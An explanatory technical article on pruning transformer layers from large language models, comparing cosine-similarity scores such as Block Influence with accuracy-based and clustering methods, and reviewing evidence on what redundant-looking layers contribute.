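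A cosine of 0.98 corresponds to an angle (its arccosine) of 0.200 radians, or 11.5 degrees. Dividing the angle in radians by π gives an angular distance of about 0.064 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Cosine | Block Influence | Angle | Angular distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 8.1° | 0.045 |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 11.5° | 0.064 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 18.2° | 0.101 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 25.8° | 0.144 |
| 0 | 1 | 90° | 0.5 |

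For a single token, angular distance and BI rank layers in the same order, but their values differ because angular distance grows roughly with the square root of BI when the angle is small. For example, *CURing Large Models* (2025) gives an angular distance of 0.0868 between layers 24 and 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.963.

The layers' separate BI scores don't determine the angular distance across a span. Suppose that ten consecutive layers each turn the state by an angular distance of 0.064. This fixes their BI scores, but the total distance depends on the directions of the turns. If all the layers turn the state the same way, the total is 0.64. If every update is perpendicular to the state and to all the other updates, the cosines multiply to 0.98¹⁰ = 0.817, and the total is about 0.20. If the later layers undo the earlier turns, the total can be 0.

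### Scores with and without brief retraining

Gromov and colleagues tested seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. They retrained the models on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text using QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores each original weight in 4 bits. Each experiment needed only one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

After retraining, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came after removing about 45–55% of the layers for the Llama 2 models, 35% for Mistral-7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Without retraining, the curves looked similar, with slightly lower scores and a slightly earlier collapse. Retraining made more difference on BoolQ, a test with yes/no questions about a passage, and had its largest effect on next-token prediction.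 There, the loss rose slowly and steadily with retraining, but without it jumped to the level of random guessing at about the same point where MMLU accuracy fell.

Llama-2-70B could still answer most of the MMLU questions it had answered correctly before, even with nearly half its layers removed. But its accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K (school math problems) and HellaSwag, fell as soon as any layers were removed. Gromov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for storing knowledge.

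To check whether long answers were the problem, they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions. Accuracy again stayed fairly flat as layers were deleted, which is evidence against the idea that errors simply build up over a long answer. But the full model scored only about 43% in this format, compared with 69% when it answered directly, so the test is weak evidence about models that benefit from writing out their reasoning. Accuracy on HellaSwag declined immediately even though the benchmark is multiple-choice, which is better evidence that answer format isn't the deciding factor.

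Where the default retraining settings did harm, Gromov and colleagues chose new ones based on MMLU accuracy, which favours the MMLU results. For Mistral-7B, settings that improved MMLU accuracy made next-token prediction worse. The effect was small compared with the collapse, so it doesn't change the overall pattern.

### Why late layers score low, and why the last one stays

Most of the deleted layers come from the upper half. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026), a paper on 3D vision models, lists similar findings for the middle-to-late layers of Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi-2 and DeepSeek models. Men and colleagues attribute the pattern to growth of the residual stream. An update of the same length changes the direction of a longer vector less, so the layer gets a lower BI score. BI therefore can't distinguish a layer that adds little from one that adds as much as earlier layers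 did, but to a longer vector. Their derivation applies to models with random weights, but they found the same high similarity in trained models.

Attention may contribute too. Many attention heads attend mostly to the start-of-text marker, which carries little information about the words that follow. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that these heads are concentrated in the deeper layers and that removing them hardly affects accuracy.

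LLaDA-8B, the diffusion model with the dominant channel, did better when pruning removed a larger share of the weights from its early layers than from its late ones, so the upper half isn't always the right place to cut.

The last layer is the main exception in ordinary models. When Men and colleagues deleted it from Llama-2-7B, perplexity on 100 book excerpts rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its attention sublayer raised perplexity to 7.65, while deleting only its feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35. Men and colleagues conclude that the last feed-forward sublayer works as part of the output head. In Gromov and colleagues' maps, spans that included the last layer usually had the largest or nearly the largest distances, so a similarity-based method tends to keep that layer.

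### Adding the size of the change

Cosine similarity measures only the angle between two states. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SimDiff*, add the size of the update itself. They score each layer as

importance = α · σ(D) + (1 − α) · BI/2

and delete the layers with the lowest values. D is either the mean squared length of the update or its mean absolute value per coordinate, and σ(D) = 1/(1 + e^(−D)) squeezes it into a fixed range. To choose the weight α, they prune the model with different values and keep the one that gives the lowest perplexity on 100 samples of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

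A perpendicular update of length 0.2 on a state of length 1 has a BI of 0.019, and so does one of length 2 on a state of length 10. The squared lengths of the updates are 0.04 and 4, so σ(D) is 0.51 for the first and 0.98 for the second, and SimDiff ranks the second layer as more important to keep. The distinction disappears for very large updates, because σ(10) and σ(100) are both almost 1.

The full Llama-3.1-8B scored 62.77% on average over eight mostly commonsense tests. Without retraining, the pruned versions scored as follows:

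| Layers removed, out of 32 | ShortGPT | SimDiff, squared | SimDiff, absolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 56.48% | 56.62% | 56.19% |
| 6 | 52.75% | 53.02% | 52.74% |
| 8 | 36.81% | 49.01% | 49.01% |
| 10 | 39.21% | 43.36% | 43.36% |
| 12 | 38.68% | 38.77% | 41.21% |

SimDiff delays the collapse by a few layers and makes almost no difference before then. On Mistral-7B with 12 layers removed, the version with absolute values had a perplexity of 47.7, compared with 1,833 for ShortGPT. The version with squared values also collapsed, with a perplexity of 1,131. Perplexity comparisons favour SimDiff because it sets α by perplexity on the same collection of text.

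The paper's headline result, SimDiff's lead over ShortGPT, comes entirely from WSC, a small test of what pronouns refer to. With a quarter of its layers removed, Llama-2-7B kept 91.44% of its average score with SimDiff and 88.45% with ShortGPT. On WSC, the SimDiff model scored 60.58, while the unpruned model scored only 37.50. On the other nine tests, ShortGPT averaged 44.03 and SimDiff 42.97.

### Restoring the lost length

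A layer that made every hidden state 20% longer without changing its direction would have a BI of 0, but deleting it would still affect the layers above. Suppose that the state has length 10 before this layer and 12 after it, and that the next layer adds a perpendicular update of length 3. In the full model, this update turns the state by 14.0 degrees. If the first layer is deleted, the next layer still adds the same update because it normalises its input first, but the state now has length 10, so the update turns it by 16.7 degrees.

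Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who are not the SimDiff team, found in *PRUNE & COMP* that every layer of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B increased the size of the hidden states, one early layer by more than 70%. Their method estimates how many times larger the state's coordinates are after a layer than before it, deletes the layer, and multiplies the state at that point by this ratio, which would be 1.2 in the example. This adds no time when the model runs, because the researchers multiply the word embeddings and the output weights of all the lower sublayers by the ratio in advance, so the state already has the right length when it reaches the deleted layer's place.

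The method deletes one layer at a time, makes the correction, and then computes the scores again. With BI as the score, the average perplexity on three text collections improved as follows, without retraining. (The paper prints the BI formula without the "1 −", so there a high value marks a layer for deletion.)

| Model | Layers removed, out of 32 | Full model | BI alone | BI with Prune&Comp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
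| Llama-2-7B | 7 | 11.65 | 33.87 | 22.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9 | 11.65 | 56.10 | 32.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5 | 8.54 | 28.73 | 14.56 |
| Llama-3-8B | 7 | 8.54 | 58.43 | 27.16 |

With five layers removed, Llama-3-8B kept 93.19% of its score on question-answering tests, about 4 points more than with BI alone. The figures combine the effects of rescaling and repeated scoring, and they suggest that much of the damage from deleting a layer comes simply from changing the length of the state. A single multiplier can't restore a direction that the deleted layer would have added, which may be why perplexity remains well above the full model's.

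### Deleting several layers at once

BI scores are measured on the intact model. Deleting a layer gives the next layer inputs that it never received in training, which changes its update and therefore the inputs to every later layer. Gromov and colleagues expect deletions near the bottom to do more damage because the error passes through more layers.

Scoring each layer separately also can't show when two layers are redundant with each other. If either layer can supply something the output head needs, deleting one does no harm, but deleting both removes it completely.

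Measuring similarity across a whole span of layers doesn't solve the problem either. This method removes the run of layers whose input and output are most similar. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, it gave the same perplexities as BI, so the two methods probably chose the same layers. On Llama-3-8B, the perplexities were close with five layers removed, at 28.73 for BI and 27.56 for the span method, but with seven removed they were 58.43 and 2,839.

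Deleting more layers can even improve the result. LLM-Streamline, from *Streamlining Redundant Layers to Compress Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), also removes a run of consecutive layers. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied it to Llama-3.1-8B without retraining, and average perplexity was over 2,000 with seven layers removed but 183 with nine. This may be because the best run of nine layers need not contain the best run of seven. But ShortGPT keeps its earlier deletions as it adds more, and its average score in the SimDiff experiments still rose from 36.81% with eight layers deleted to 39.21% with ten. Both scores are poor, so this doesn't make ten deletions a good choice, but it does show that the damage from deleting several layers isn't the sum of the damage from deleting each one alone.

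Scoring the layers again after every deletion, as Prune&Comp does, accounts for some of these interactions. Because each deletion damages the model being scored, Chen and colleagues correct the length before scoring again.

### Using the whole similarity map

Yun and colleagues argue that comparing only neighbours, or only the ends of one run, misses the way similarity is spread over the stack. The average cosine over all pairs of different layers was about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.64 in Qwen3-14B. Their method, LoRP, works as follows:

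1. Compute the cosine similarity between the inputs of every pair of layers, using 128 texts.
2. Average the similarity over all pairs. The higher the average, the more groups the method will form, from two to four.
3. Sort the layers into groups with spectral clustering, an algorithm that takes all the pairwise similarities into account. The layers in a group need not be neighbours.
4. Delete the layer in each group that is most similar to the rest of its group, but never the first or last layer of the model.
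5. Continue with the group whose remaining layers are most alike, until enough layers are gone.

None of the models in this comparison had any retraining. The scores are average perplexities over three text collections.

| Model | Layers removed | Full model | ShortGPT | LoRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 32 | 8.50 | 67.21 | 41.95 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 7 of 32 | 14.34 | 30.02 | 24.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 of 36 | 13.69 | 262.67 | 27.92 |
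| Qwen3-14B | 11 of 40 | 12.14 | 276.50 | 37.44 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 11 of 40 | 13.85 | 357.93 | 50.86 |

The large gains for the two Qwen models fit the explanation, since the similarity between their layers extends across the whole stack. But Mistral-Nemo gained about as much, and Yun and colleagues count it among the models whose similar layers lie close together. They set the thresholds for the number of groups after experiments on the models in the study, so other models may gain less.

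Studies disagree about whether deleting scattered layers does more harm than deleting a single run of consecutive ones. Gromov and colleagues expected it to, because every gap creates another mismatch between a layer and its input. Sajjad and colleagues' experiments on BERT and XLNet supported this, as removing alternate layers did more damage than removing the top ones. But LoRP, which can leave several gaps, gave lower perplexity on all five models than LLM-Streamline, which leaves only one. Several small mismatches may be less harmful than one large one, at least when the model isn't retrained afterward.

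Yun and colleagues point out that a high average cosine doesn't prove that layers perform redundant computation. An outlier channel could also produce a high average. Which layers seem redundant may also depend on the objective used to find them. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* cites a 2026 result that the pattern in Llama and Qwen models changes substantially with that objective.

### What retraining makes up for

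Men and colleagues replaced the deleted layers with small trained networks, as LLM-Streamline had done. Training on 50 billion tokens raised the pruned Llama-2-7B's average score from 41.22 to 43.16, recovering about 30% of the drop from the full model's 47.78. Its XSum score rose only from 0.67 to 4.89. These gains are modest for so much training, considering that Gromov and colleagues used less than 1% as many tokens for healing.

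Retraining can make the choice of layers less important. Gromov and colleagues also tried deleting the layers just below the last one without measuring similarity. Before retraining, Llama-2-70B's accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ quickly fell towards chance. After retraining, the model did almost as well as with the similarity-based choice. *CURing Large Models*, which compresses the weights of the chosen layers instead of deleting them, likewise found angular distance only slightly better than choosing the last layers.

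After retraining, the two versions of SimDiff also performed almost equally well. With 12 of its 32 layers removed, Llama-3.1-8B kept 61.76% of its average score with the version that uses squared values and 65.65% with the one that uses absolute values. After one pass of LoRA training on a set of instructions, the figures were 81.10% and 80.54%. Comparing pruning methods without retraining can therefore exaggerate how much the methods differ in practice.

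### Grouping distant layers

When more layers are deleted, the choice of layers can still matter after retraining. Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, halved the depth of 13 language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their method treats the similarity map as a network of connected layers and divides it into groups, one for each layer the shortened model will have. It keeps the layer with the highest BI from each group, which can include layers far apart, and then trains the shortened model with LoRA. The paper calls this graph-guided fusion, but the method doesn't merge any weights.

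The method groups layers by cosine similarity, or by CKA if cosine similarity produces groups of very uneven size. It orders the retained layers by the lowest layer in each group, so a layer can end up earlier in the sequence than it was in the original model.

Usama and Jung justify the approach by counting pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8. Across the 13 models, 3.6 to 15.9 times as many of these pairs were non-adjacent as adjacent. But a model has many more non-adjacent pairs overall. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, which form 27 adjacent pairs and 351 non-adjacent pairs. Of the adjacent pairs, 26 (96%) met the threshold, compared with 125 (36%) of the non-adjacent pairs. Adjacent layers in that model are still much more likely to be similar, though a method that compares only adjacent layers misses many similar pairs.

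The results are better evidence for the method. All the models had the same retraining, and graph-guided fusion gave lower perplexity than ShortGPT on 12 of the 13, and the difference was statistically significant on ten. The largest reduction was 50%, on Qwen3-4B, while perplexity was 13.4% higher on Mistral-7B. On Qwen2.5-7B, grouping distant layers gave 41% lower perplexity than a method restricted to consecutive ones. The shortened Qwen2.5-7B had 46% fewer parameters and generated text 84% faster.

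Usama and Jung also tried keeping the layer most similar to the others in a group of layers with similar hidden states. This gave higher perplexity than keeping the layer with the highest BI, the one that changed its input most. Perplexity was 35.01 instead of 26.65 on Qwen2.5-7B, and 449.88 instead of 35.25 on Llama-3.1-8B.

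## When a layer that changes little still matters

A layer that barely changes the direction of the hidden state can still contribute a lot to the output, because later layers take that state as input and can respond strongly to a small difference in it. Block Influence and similar scores are based on the assumption that such a layer contributes little, so a very low score can belong to a layer that does nothing, one that improves the prediction slightly, or one that the rest of the model can't work without.

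### Three kinds of redundancy

Hartman, Jayaraman and colleagues (2026), in *Skip-It?*, define several kinds of redundancy for vision-language models, which take in images and text together and answer in text. Let X be the hidden state before a layer, Y the state after it, both scaled to length 1, and Z the correct answer to the task. The three main kinds are:

- **Geometric:** the average cosine distance between X and Y, which is 1 − cos(X, Y), is below a small number ε.
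- **Functional:** the best possible prediction of Z from Y is nearly the same as the best possible prediction from X. The average squared difference between the two predictions is below ε.
- **Informational:** X leaves almost no uncertainty about Y. The conditional entropy H(Y|X), which measures that uncertainty, is below ε.

Informational redundancy can't show which layers to delete, because a layer's complete input always determines its output, even when the model needs that layer. Hartman and colleagues make the same point and find the concept more useful for comparing tokens.

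They also prove that geometric redundancy implies functional redundancy, but only if the best prediction changes smoothly, meaning by at most α times any change in Y and at most β times any change in X. In that case, if the average cosine distance is below ε/2, the functional difference is below 2(α² + β²)ε. For a cosine distance just under 0.01, the bound is 0.08 if α and β are both 1, and 8 if they are both 10. When the predictions are lists of class probabilities, their squared difference never exceeds 2, so a bound of 8 is uninformative.

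This definition of functional redundancy is also too lenient for depth pruning, which requires that the shortened model still perform the task. The best possible predictor may be a network that nobody has trained, but the shortened model has to use its existing later layers. A layer that only rotates the hidden states would count as redundant, even though the output head may fail without it.

In the vision-language models, the image tokens changed little in the early and late layers. But how much a change matters depends on which parts of the model use it. Only the text tokens produce the answer, so if they hardly attend to the image tokens in the last layers, the image tokens can be left out there even if they change a lot.

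### How later layers amplify a small change

Suppose that a layer adds an update u to the hidden state h, and that the next layer then adds an update g, which depends on its input. The state after both layers is h + u + g(h + u). Without the first layer it is h + g(h). The difference is

u + [g(h + u) − g(h)]

Block Influence measures only how much u changes the direction of the state. The term in brackets is the next layer's response to u. This response can be larger than u or cancel part of it, and every later layer adds its own response.

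For example, let h have length 1 and let u be perpendicular to it with length 0.1. Block Influence is then about 0.005. If each of the next ten layers enlarges the difference made by u by 20%, it grows to 0.1 · 1.2¹⁰, or 0.62. If each layer reduces it by 10%, it shrinks to 0.035. The layer that added u has the same Block Influence in both cases.

Models that normalise before each sublayer probably amplify changes less near the top. Sun, Song and colleagues found that the deeper layers of LLaMA2-7B pass on changes in their input almost unaltered. The effect of a small update can grow more if the update is in the lower or middle part of such a model.

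### A transformer that fails without its lowest-scoring layer

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, prove that amplification can make Block Influence a misleading measure of a layer's importance. For any set of labelled examples and any small ε, they construct a transformer that classifies every example correctly. One of its layers has a Block Influence of exactly ε, the lowest in the model, yet removing that layer reduces accuracy to zero.

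A simplified version of the proof needs only three coordinates and three layers. Every input starts as (0, 1, 0) and belongs to class A. The output head chooses class A if the first coordinate is larger than the second, and class B otherwise. It ignores the third coordinate. With convenient numbers, the construction works as follows:

1. Layer 1 adds 10 to the third coordinate. This turns the state a long way but has no effect on the answer.
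2. Layer 2 adds 1 to the first coordinate. The state is already long, so this hardly turns it.
3. Layer 3 adds ten times the first coordinate to itself and subtracts 10 from the third.

| | Full model | Without layer 2 | Block Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.900 |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 10) | (0, 1, 10) | 0.005 |
| After layer 3 | (11, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.892 |
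| Answer | A | B | |

Replacing the 10s with larger numbers brings layer 2's score as close to 0 as desired. The score is low because of the third coordinate, which has the same effect on it as the outlier channel in LLaDA-8B. Without that coordinate, layer 2 would change the state from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and have a Block Influence of 0.29.

The general proof gives each example its own token, so the starting state already contains the label. Layer 2 copies the correct class into the coordinates that the output head uses, and layer 3 amplifies it and adds a weak signal for a wrong class. If layer 2 is removed, only the wrong signal remains. With an odd number of classes, the examples of one class would still be classified correctly even without layer 2, a flaw that Hinostroza and colleagues acknowledge and consider easy to fix.

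The theorem rules out any guarantee based on cosine similarity alone. However low the score, we need to know something about the later layers before we can call a deletion safe. But the theorem doesn't show that training produces such layers, or how common they are. The constructed model has memorised its examples and doesn't use attention. It would also be easy to repair. In the three-coordinate version, layer 2 adds the same vector to every input, so an engineer could replace the layer with that constant and lose nothing.

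### Removing one layer at a time from trained models

To find out how well the score works in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from three 32-layer language models, Pythia, Mistral and OLMo, and measured the accuracy that remained. Their alternative score for a layer is

relevance = 1 − (accuracy without the layer − guessing) / (accuracy of the full model − guessing)

where a result below guessing counts as guessing. If the full model scores 80%, guessing earns 25% and the model without the layer scores 58%, the relevance is 1 − 33/55, or 0.4. A layer that makes no difference has a relevance of 0, and one whose removal improves the model has a negative relevance.

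They compared this with cosine similarity on ten datasets, including web text, programming instructions, math problems and six multiple-choice tests. They left out the first two and last two layers of each model because these are obviously important. The remaining 28 layers and ten datasets give 280 pairs of scores per model.

| Model | Correlation of Block Influence with the change in accuracy | Share of variance explained |
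|---|---|---|
| Pythia | −0.46 | 21% |
| Mistral | −0.23 | 5% |
| OLMo | −0.15 | 2% |

The negative sign is expected, since removing a layer with a high Block Influence should lower accuracy more. The relationship is weak, though, especially in OLMo. OLMo's layer 16 has a very low Block Influence, but removing it lowered accuracy by an average of 66% across the ten datasets, and reduced it to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science questions.

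Hinostroza and colleagues describe layer 16 as a case of the "snowball effect" in their theorem. That is plausible for a layer halfway up the stack, but they infer it from the low score and the large loss without tracing how the difference grows from layer to layer. The layer might instead make a small change that the output head uses directly.

The correlations probably understate how useful cosine similarity is for choosing layers. They exclude the first and last layers, which have both high scores and large effects and would have raised the correlations. The researchers also prepared the text differently for the two scores. For cosine similarity, they joined examples into sequences of up to several thousand tokens and averaged over all the tokens. For accuracy on the four datasets without multiple-choice questions, they checked only the last token of each example.

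### Does cosine similarity misrank 93.8% of layers?

The paper also ranks the 28 layers by each score and reports that cosine similarity misestimated a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. This rate is high partly because any difference between the two ranks counts as an error, even when a layer is fifth by one score and sixth by the other. A random ranking would get 27 of the 28 layers wrong on average, or 96.4%. Over all 840 cases, cosine similarity produced about 52 exact matches, compared with 30 expected by chance.

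We also shouldn't expect the cosine ranking to match the accuracy ranking exactly. Removing different middle layers often has nearly the same effect on accuracy, so a few test questions can change their order. The accuracy ranking also varies between datasets while the cosine ranking hardly does, so no single ranking could match the accuracy rankings on all ten datasets.

Large errors alone made up 53.6% of cases. The paper marks the boundary between small and large errors by colour in a plot, and how to interpret this percentage depends on where that boundary lies. A random ranking would be off by more than three places in 76.5% of cases, by more than five in 64.5%, and by more than seven in 53.6%. The correlations and the example of layer 16 are therefore better evidence against cosine similarity than either percentage.

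### The same layer on different tasks

A model's cosine similarities barely change with the input text, but the effect of removing a layer on accuracy depends on the task. Removing layer 14 from OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on math problems and by about 1% on programming instructions. Removing layer 23 from Mistral raised accuracy by about 25% on the math problems and lowered it by about 6% on the programming instructions.

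After putting both scores on the same scale, Hinostroza and colleagues confirm that the accuracy scores vary significantly more between datasets than the cosine scores do. Some of that variation could be noise, since accuracy on a limited number of questions fluctuates more than a cosine averaged over many thousands of tokens. But when they increased the number of examples for Llama-3-8B, the pattern settled at about 500, which suggests that much of the difference is real.

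Gromov and colleagues found that accuracy on HellaSwag fell as soon as they removed layers chosen by cosine similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues instead chose layers by accuracy on the training questions of the same task, and Llama-3-8B still scored above 75% on HellaSwag with 22% of its layers removed. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the model could lose only about two layers without much harm. The early decline on HellaSwag was therefore partly due to the choice of layers, but multi-step arithmetic remained sensitive to layer removal even with the better choice.

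A layer's importance also depends on which other layers are present. When the researchers removed layers from Mistral one by one, layer 17 became much more important for math once later layers were missing. Layer 31 became less important after layer 23 was removed, perhaps because it had been correcting that layer's errors. Accuracy on the math problems was 22% when the researchers removed the eight lowest-ranked layers at once, but 44% when they recomputed the scores after each deletion and so removed a different set of eight.

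### The price of measuring accuracy

Scoring layers by accuracy tests functional redundancy directly. It works very well when the scoring data resemble the final task, but badly when they don't. The following table gives Llama-3-8B's average score on eight multiple-choice tests with 25% of the model removed and no retraining. The full model averaged 69.99.

| Data for scoring the layers | Cosine similarity | Accuracy |
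|---|---|---|
| Training questions from each test, one pruned model per test | 59.54 | 67.49 |
| A mixture of training questions from all eight tests | 60.10 | 65.04 |
| C4, a collection of web text | 59.69 | 50.23 |

On web text, the ranking of the two methods reverses. Engineers who don't know what a model will be used for may therefore do better with cosine similarity, even though it explains the effect of single layers poorly. The accuracy method's advantage in the first two rows also comes partly from using the correct answers, which cosine similarity doesn't. Data from some tasks can be used to choose layers for others. Layers chosen with easy science questions gave an average of 63.18, but no other task's data worked well for MMLU or BoolQ.

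Scoring layers by accuracy is slow because it needs one run through the scoring data for every layer that might be removed, while cosine similarity needs one run for all layers together. Shortening Llama-3-8B by a quarter took 4.6 hours on average with accuracy and 8.6 minutes with cosine similarity. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that cutting a 70-billion-parameter model to half its depth using accuracy would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end graphics processors, depending on the data. Removing the least important layer at each step is also not guaranteed to find the best combination of layers to remove.

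Retraining on each test's own training questions reduces the benefit. The next table shows the average after retraining, computed from the individual results on the same eight tests.

| Share of layers removed | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by cosine similarity | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 73.2 | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| 50% | 60.9 | 53.6 | 46.9 |

With a quarter of the layers gone, the two methods were practically equal. Random removal was about 10 points worse, although Hinostroza and colleagues call it competitive and write that the choice of layers hardly matters at this point. With half the layers gone, choosing by accuracy was clearly better. All these averages are somewhat too high, because the researchers used the test questions to pick the best of ten rounds of retraining.

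### Idle, refining or needed later

Deleting layers shows that they matter but not what they contribute. Layers that look alike could be idle, could each refine the same prediction a little, or could make small changes that later layers build on. These explanations imply different results from deleting layers, reordering them, or looking for effects in later layers.

| What the similar layers do | Deleting one | Changing their order | Effect on later layers' updates |
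|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No harm | No harm | None |
| Refine the same prediction | Some harm | Little harm | Small |
| Make changes that later layers need | Possibly severe harm | Harm | Large |

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models of several sizes. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of the original models' top next-token predictions. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

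In the middle of the stack, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. This is evidence that the middle layers are not idle, because deleting an idle layer would do no harm. A swap keeps both layers' updates and changes only the input each update is computed from. If that input changes little, so does the update. Middle layers therefore seem to contribute something that depends only weakly on their exact position.

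Lad and colleagues compare prediction to a vote because residual connections let many small parts of the network contribute, so losing one rarely changes the result. To test this, they trained simple classifiers to predict whether a word would end in "-ing" from the activity of neurons that raise or lower the probability of particular next tokens. Groups of neurons predicted the ending better than any single neuron.

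### Running the middle layers in a different order

*Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun, Pickett and colleagues, 2024) altered runs of middle layers in Llama 2 and BERT-Large. Llama 2 was not retrained, but BERT had its usual fine-tuning for each task. The hidden states in the middle of Llama 2 were highly similar to one another and different from those at either end, so the experiment directly tests a block of similar layers.

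| Change to the middle layers | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace them all with copies of the centre layer | By far the worst; performance soon falls to guessing |
| Skip them | Gradual decline |
| Run them side by side on the same input and average the results | Better than skipping |
| Run them in reverse order | Better than running them side by side |
| Run them in random order | Better than reverse order |
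| Run them side by side, and feed the average back in three times | Smallest loss overall |

If the middle layers all did the same thing, copies of the centre layer would have worked. Their failure shows that layers that do different work can produce similar hidden states. Copying was worse than skipping because it repeatedly adds the wrong update, while skipping leaves out useful ones. The researchers found that repeating one layer moved the hidden states steadily away from those the rest of the model normally receives.

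The results of changing the layer order favour refinement for many tasks. Running layers in reverse or random order worked better than leaving them out, so their updates were still useful when their inputs came from unfamiliar layers. Math and abstract reasoning declined fastest under most of the changes, and running layers side by side caused a gradual decline on every test except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model set up a shopping problem correctly but calculated 3 × 16.50 as 50.50. Arithmetic apparently needs some layers to work on the results of earlier ones.

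Sun, Pickett and colleagues found nearly the same pattern in Mistral-7B, but Pythia-6.9B's performance fell more, particularly when they changed the order of its layers.

### Which layers do later ones depend on?

The most direct test is to skip a layer and see how much the updates of later layers change. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* reports this for Llama 3.1 70B on ten GSM8K problems. If u is a later layer's normal update and u′ its update after the skip, the effect is

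‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖

The researchers took the largest value over all tokens and problems, so that a layer would count even if later layers depended on it only occasionally.

Neighbouring hidden states had a very high cosine similarity throughout the model, often close to 1. Skipping a layer in the first half still had a strong effect on later updates, so later layers depend on the small changes these layers make. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later updates, but it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The upper layers' contributions were therefore important but largely independent of one another.

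Another experiment skipped a layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on them, except for a few layers at the very top. Layers in this half therefore seem to work on the token the model is about to produce, without preparing results for later ones. Predictions made by applying the output head to intermediate states support this. From about the same depth, they began to approach the final predictions quickly, and the five most likely tokens increasingly matched.

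The measurement uses the largest effect, so a lower layer could score highly because of a single token in a single problem. This makes the low values in the second half more convincing than the high values in the first. The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from ten math problems, although smaller and larger Llama 3.1 models showed the same difference between the halves.

If layers built long chains of results, the model should use its upper layers more on harder problems. The researchers found instead that the average depth of the layers that mattered for later tokens stayed the same as math problems became more difficult and as questions required more steps. They also trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the 1.5B version. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model takes smaller steps through much the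 same computation. That would explain why its neighbouring layers are so similar, and every layer would still contribute. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models.

Qwen 3 32B is an exception to the division into halves. Its lower layers had little influence on one another's updates for later tokens, as if each were adding its own information to the residual stream. Around layer 40, the model began to combine this information, and from then on nearly all the earlier layers mattered. Checking only the next few layers would have made the lower ones look unimportant.
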